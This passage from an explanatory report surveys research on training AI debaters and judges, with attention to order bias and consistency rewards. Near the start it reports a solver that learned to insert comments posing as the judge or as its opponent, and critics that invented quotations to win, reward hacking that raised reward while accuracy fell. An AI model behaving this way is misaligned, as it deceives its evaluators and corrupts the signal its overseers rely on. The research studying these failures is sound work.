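
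They also found that training on fewer problems hurt performance on new problems much more when the reward came from the right answers than when it came from the judge. They suggest this is because a judge's weaknesses may be similar across questions, while mathematical skill is more specific to the question. A habit that impresses the judge could then help a debater in every debate.

An opponent can make such habits less rewarding. When Kenton and colleagues trained a solver with no critic, it learned to insert comments posing as the judge or as Bob. About 90% of its solutions contained these comments 30% of the way through training, and nearly all did by 60%. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. A solver trained with a critic didn't insert such comments late in training, although it still took shortcuts and occasionally declared a problem flawed. Its accuracy peaked at 74.7%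 and stayed near that level as training continued. Accuracy peaked at 72.6% without a critic and at 77.3% for a model rewarded for right answers.

The critic learned to point out steps that the solver had skipped, but also to quibble over the wording of problems. With a weaker judge, it often invented quotations or accused the solver of misreading the question. Telling the critic to act as an "Honest Broker" and confirm correct solutions made no difference by the end of training, because it was rewarded when the solver lost.

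Kenton and colleagues also describe a concurrent experiment on easier mathematics problems, where solvers became more accurate but critics learned to win with spurious objections. Carro and colleagues (2026) cite theoretical work showing that a judge's systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win. A more diverse jury might reduce this risk.

### How training experiments have handled the order

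In 2024, Arnesen and colleagues gave the first evidence that training debaters to win can make a judge more accurate. They trained Llama 3 8B, a small open model, on transcripts of earlier debates and then had it debate copies of itself. The judge was GPT-4-Turbo, fine-tuned on human judgments, which made its stated confidence better match how often it was right. Each debate had two rounds of simultaneous speeches about a short story that the judge couldn't read, and the judge saw the debaters in random order.

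The debaters got better at winning debates during training. In a tournament between versions saved at different stages, the ratings implied that the first version would win 31% of its debates and the last 67%. Each pair debated every question twice, swapping sides, and the debater with the higher average confidence from the judge won. When each version debated a copy of itself on 433 questions, the judge was 4 percentage points more accurate with the last version than with the first, although training had used only the judge's confidence and not the correct answers.

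The debaters seem to have learned, at least in part, to present better evidence. The last version used 96% more quoted words than the first. A second judge, GPT-4o, which had no special training, ranked the versions almost the same way as the first judge. The correlation between the two judges' win rates was 0.98, compared with only 0.51 for models trained to persuade the judge without an opponent. Debaters that had learned to exploit one judge's quirks would probably have done less well with another, but both judges are OpenAI models and might share a bias toward certain kinds of speech.

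The experiment doesn't show how much random order contributed to the 4 points, because all of the debates used it. A direct test would train three copies of the same model, one with a fixed order, one with a random order, and one with each debate judged in both orders. A separate judge would then read all of their debates in both orders. In half of the runs, the trainer could hide the debaters' positions in the order to see whether knowing them changes the habits they learn.

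In the 2026 experiment by Kenton and colleagues, every debate began with a solution, followed by a critique, so the debaters had no equivalent turns to swap. The closest they came to changing the order was adding a rebuttal, which gave the solver the last word. The rebuttal made both the judge's verdicts and the solver's answers more accurate when the judge was weakened by having to answer in under fifty words without reasoning first. In preliminary runs with the standard judge, it made no difference.

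The rebuttal adds an argument as well as changing who speaks last, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of the last word. The solver also used its rebuttals to attack the critic in bold type and capital letters. It evidently learned how to use the last word, as one would expect from the proof for a debater that knows its role.

The training method removed one source of noise, the constant advantage of speaking at a particular point in the debate. At a randomly chosen turn, the model wrote several alternative speeches, and the trainer compared the rewards that followed. All the alternatives had the same role and place in the debate, so this advantage could not make one look better than another. But it could still shrink the differences between their rewards. If the critic wins almost every time, all of the solver's alternatives get almost no reward, and the solver has little to learn from.

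### Judges trained to ignore the order

Researchers can train a judge to give the same verdict in both orders instead of balancing a biased one. In *J1*, Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained model judges on 22,000 pairs of answers, each with a known better answer. The basic version gave a judge a reward of 1 for each correct verdict, while another version gave the reward only if the judge was right in both orders.

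The next table shows results for an 8-billion-parameter judge on a large set of pairs with objectively correct and incorrect answers. The shares follow from the accuracies that Whitehouse and colleagues report for each order and for both orders together.

| Training | Right in both orders | Right in one order | Wrong in both orders | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.2% | 48.4% | 21.4% | 54.4% |
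| Each pair in one random order | 38.3% | 39.3% | 22.4% | 58.0% |
| Each pair in both orders | 39.1% | 39.4% | 21.5% | 58.8% |
| Both orders, reward only if right twice | 43.9% | 28.8% | 27.3% | 58.3% |

The stricter reward made the judge much more consistent but no more accurate. Compared with ordinary training on both orders, the share of pairs judged correctly in only one order fell by 10.6 percentage points. The share judged correctly in both orders rose by 4.8 points, and the share judged incorrectly in both rose by 5.8. Average accuracy counts a pair judged correctly in only one order as half right, so the two increases nearly cancelled out. By the researchers' own slightly lower count, reversed verdicts fell from 36.8% to 28.7%.

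Rewarding a judge only when it is right in both orders encourages it to be more consistent, even if it becomes no more accurate. If a judge is right 60% of the time on hard pairs and guesses separately in each order, it will be right twice on only 36% of them. If it instead chooses the same answer in both orders, it will be right twice on 60%. Its reward rises by two-thirds while its accuracy stays at 60%. The judge can base that choice on any feature that stays with the answer when the order is swapped, including the answer's length.

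Training the judge on both orders of each pair, rather than one random order, hardly helped on this test. On JudgeBench, a smaller set of difficult pairs, it reduced reversed verdicts from 32.9% to 27.7%. The stricter reward lowered them only a little further, to 26.0%, and the judge's accuracy still differed by 12 points between the two orders. Ordinary training on both orders had produced a gap about as large in the opposite direction.

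A more capable judge, the 70-billion-parameter version, did better on both measures. With ordinary training on both orders, it reversed 21.9% of its verdicts on the larger test and was right 72.6% of the time. Some of the smaller judge's inconsistency probably came from its limited ability to identify the better answer.

Zheng, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Selection Bias in Large Language Models via Permutation-Aware GRPO*, rewarded agreement separately from accuracy. Each verdict scored +1 if it was correct and −1 if it was incorrect. It also scored +1 if the judge chose the same answer in the other order, and −1 if it didn't. Apart from small adjustments for length and format, two right verdicts scored 2 each, two wrong ones scored 0 each, and a split pair, with one right and one wrong, averaged −1. The judge could therefore raise its reward by turning a split into two wrong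 verdicts.

With the agreement reward, Llama 3.1 8B's consistency on MT-Bench rose from 80.6% to 83.1%, while its accuracy fell from 75.7% to 75.2%. In ordinary training of this kind, the judge makes several attempts at the same prompt and learns from the ones that beat the average. A judge that always picks the first slot gets the same result every time, so it learns nothing. The full method also compares attempts across both orders, which exposes this habit because the same choice succeeds in one order and fails in the other.

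With both changes, consistency on MT-Bench reached 88.0% and accuracy reached 77.6%, so the two can rise together, though they don't always. On RewardBench, the full method raised the same judge's consistency by 5.8 points over ordinary training but its accuracy by only 0.1. Doubling the weight on agreement raised MT-Bench consistency to 88.6% but lowered accuracy to 76.5%.

The consistency was also partly specific to the swap used in training, which moved the answers' letters and positions together. On JudgeBench, the trained judge chose the same answer 58.3% of the time after that swap, 79.0% when only the letters changed, and 45.5% when only the positions changed. Anyone who plans to use such a judge for debates should test it with the kind of swap the debates will use.

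Other judge-training work has had similar results. *ConsistRM* (2026) uses the consistency of a judge's own outputs to produce its training labels. It reports that this raised a score for consistent judgments in both orders by 5.3 points, compared with 1.4 for ordinary fine-tuning. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) compared two versions of a judge and found that the less bias-sensitive one did better on two general benchmarks and worse on two others. Cai and colleagues treat agreement with people as a separate problem from order. After removing the slot effect, they use a limited number of human comparisons to correct what remains.

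A more consistent judge would give debaters less noisy rewards and, in close debates, a larger reward for improving a speech. If training reduced b from 2 to 0, the slope at d = 1 would rise from 0.121 to 0.197. The increase would be the same for jargon as for evidence. If the judge became consistent by relying more on length, debaters would learn more efficiently than before to write longer speeches.

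A judge that scores each answer separately can't be biased by the order of the answers. Whitehouse and colleagues also trained a judge of this kind. The 8-billion-parameter version gave the better answer a higher score on 53.8% of pairs in the larger test and gave both answers the same score on 9.4%. If each tie counts as half correct, its accuracy is 58.5%, almost the same as that of the judges that compared two answers.

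Separate scoring would also give up some of the accuracy a judge gains from debate. Arnesen and colleagues tested speeches written without an opponent, one set for each answer. The judge was right 72% of the time when it scored the two sets separately and 75% when it read them together. In full debates, where the debaters could also read and answer each other's speeches, it was right 77% of the time.
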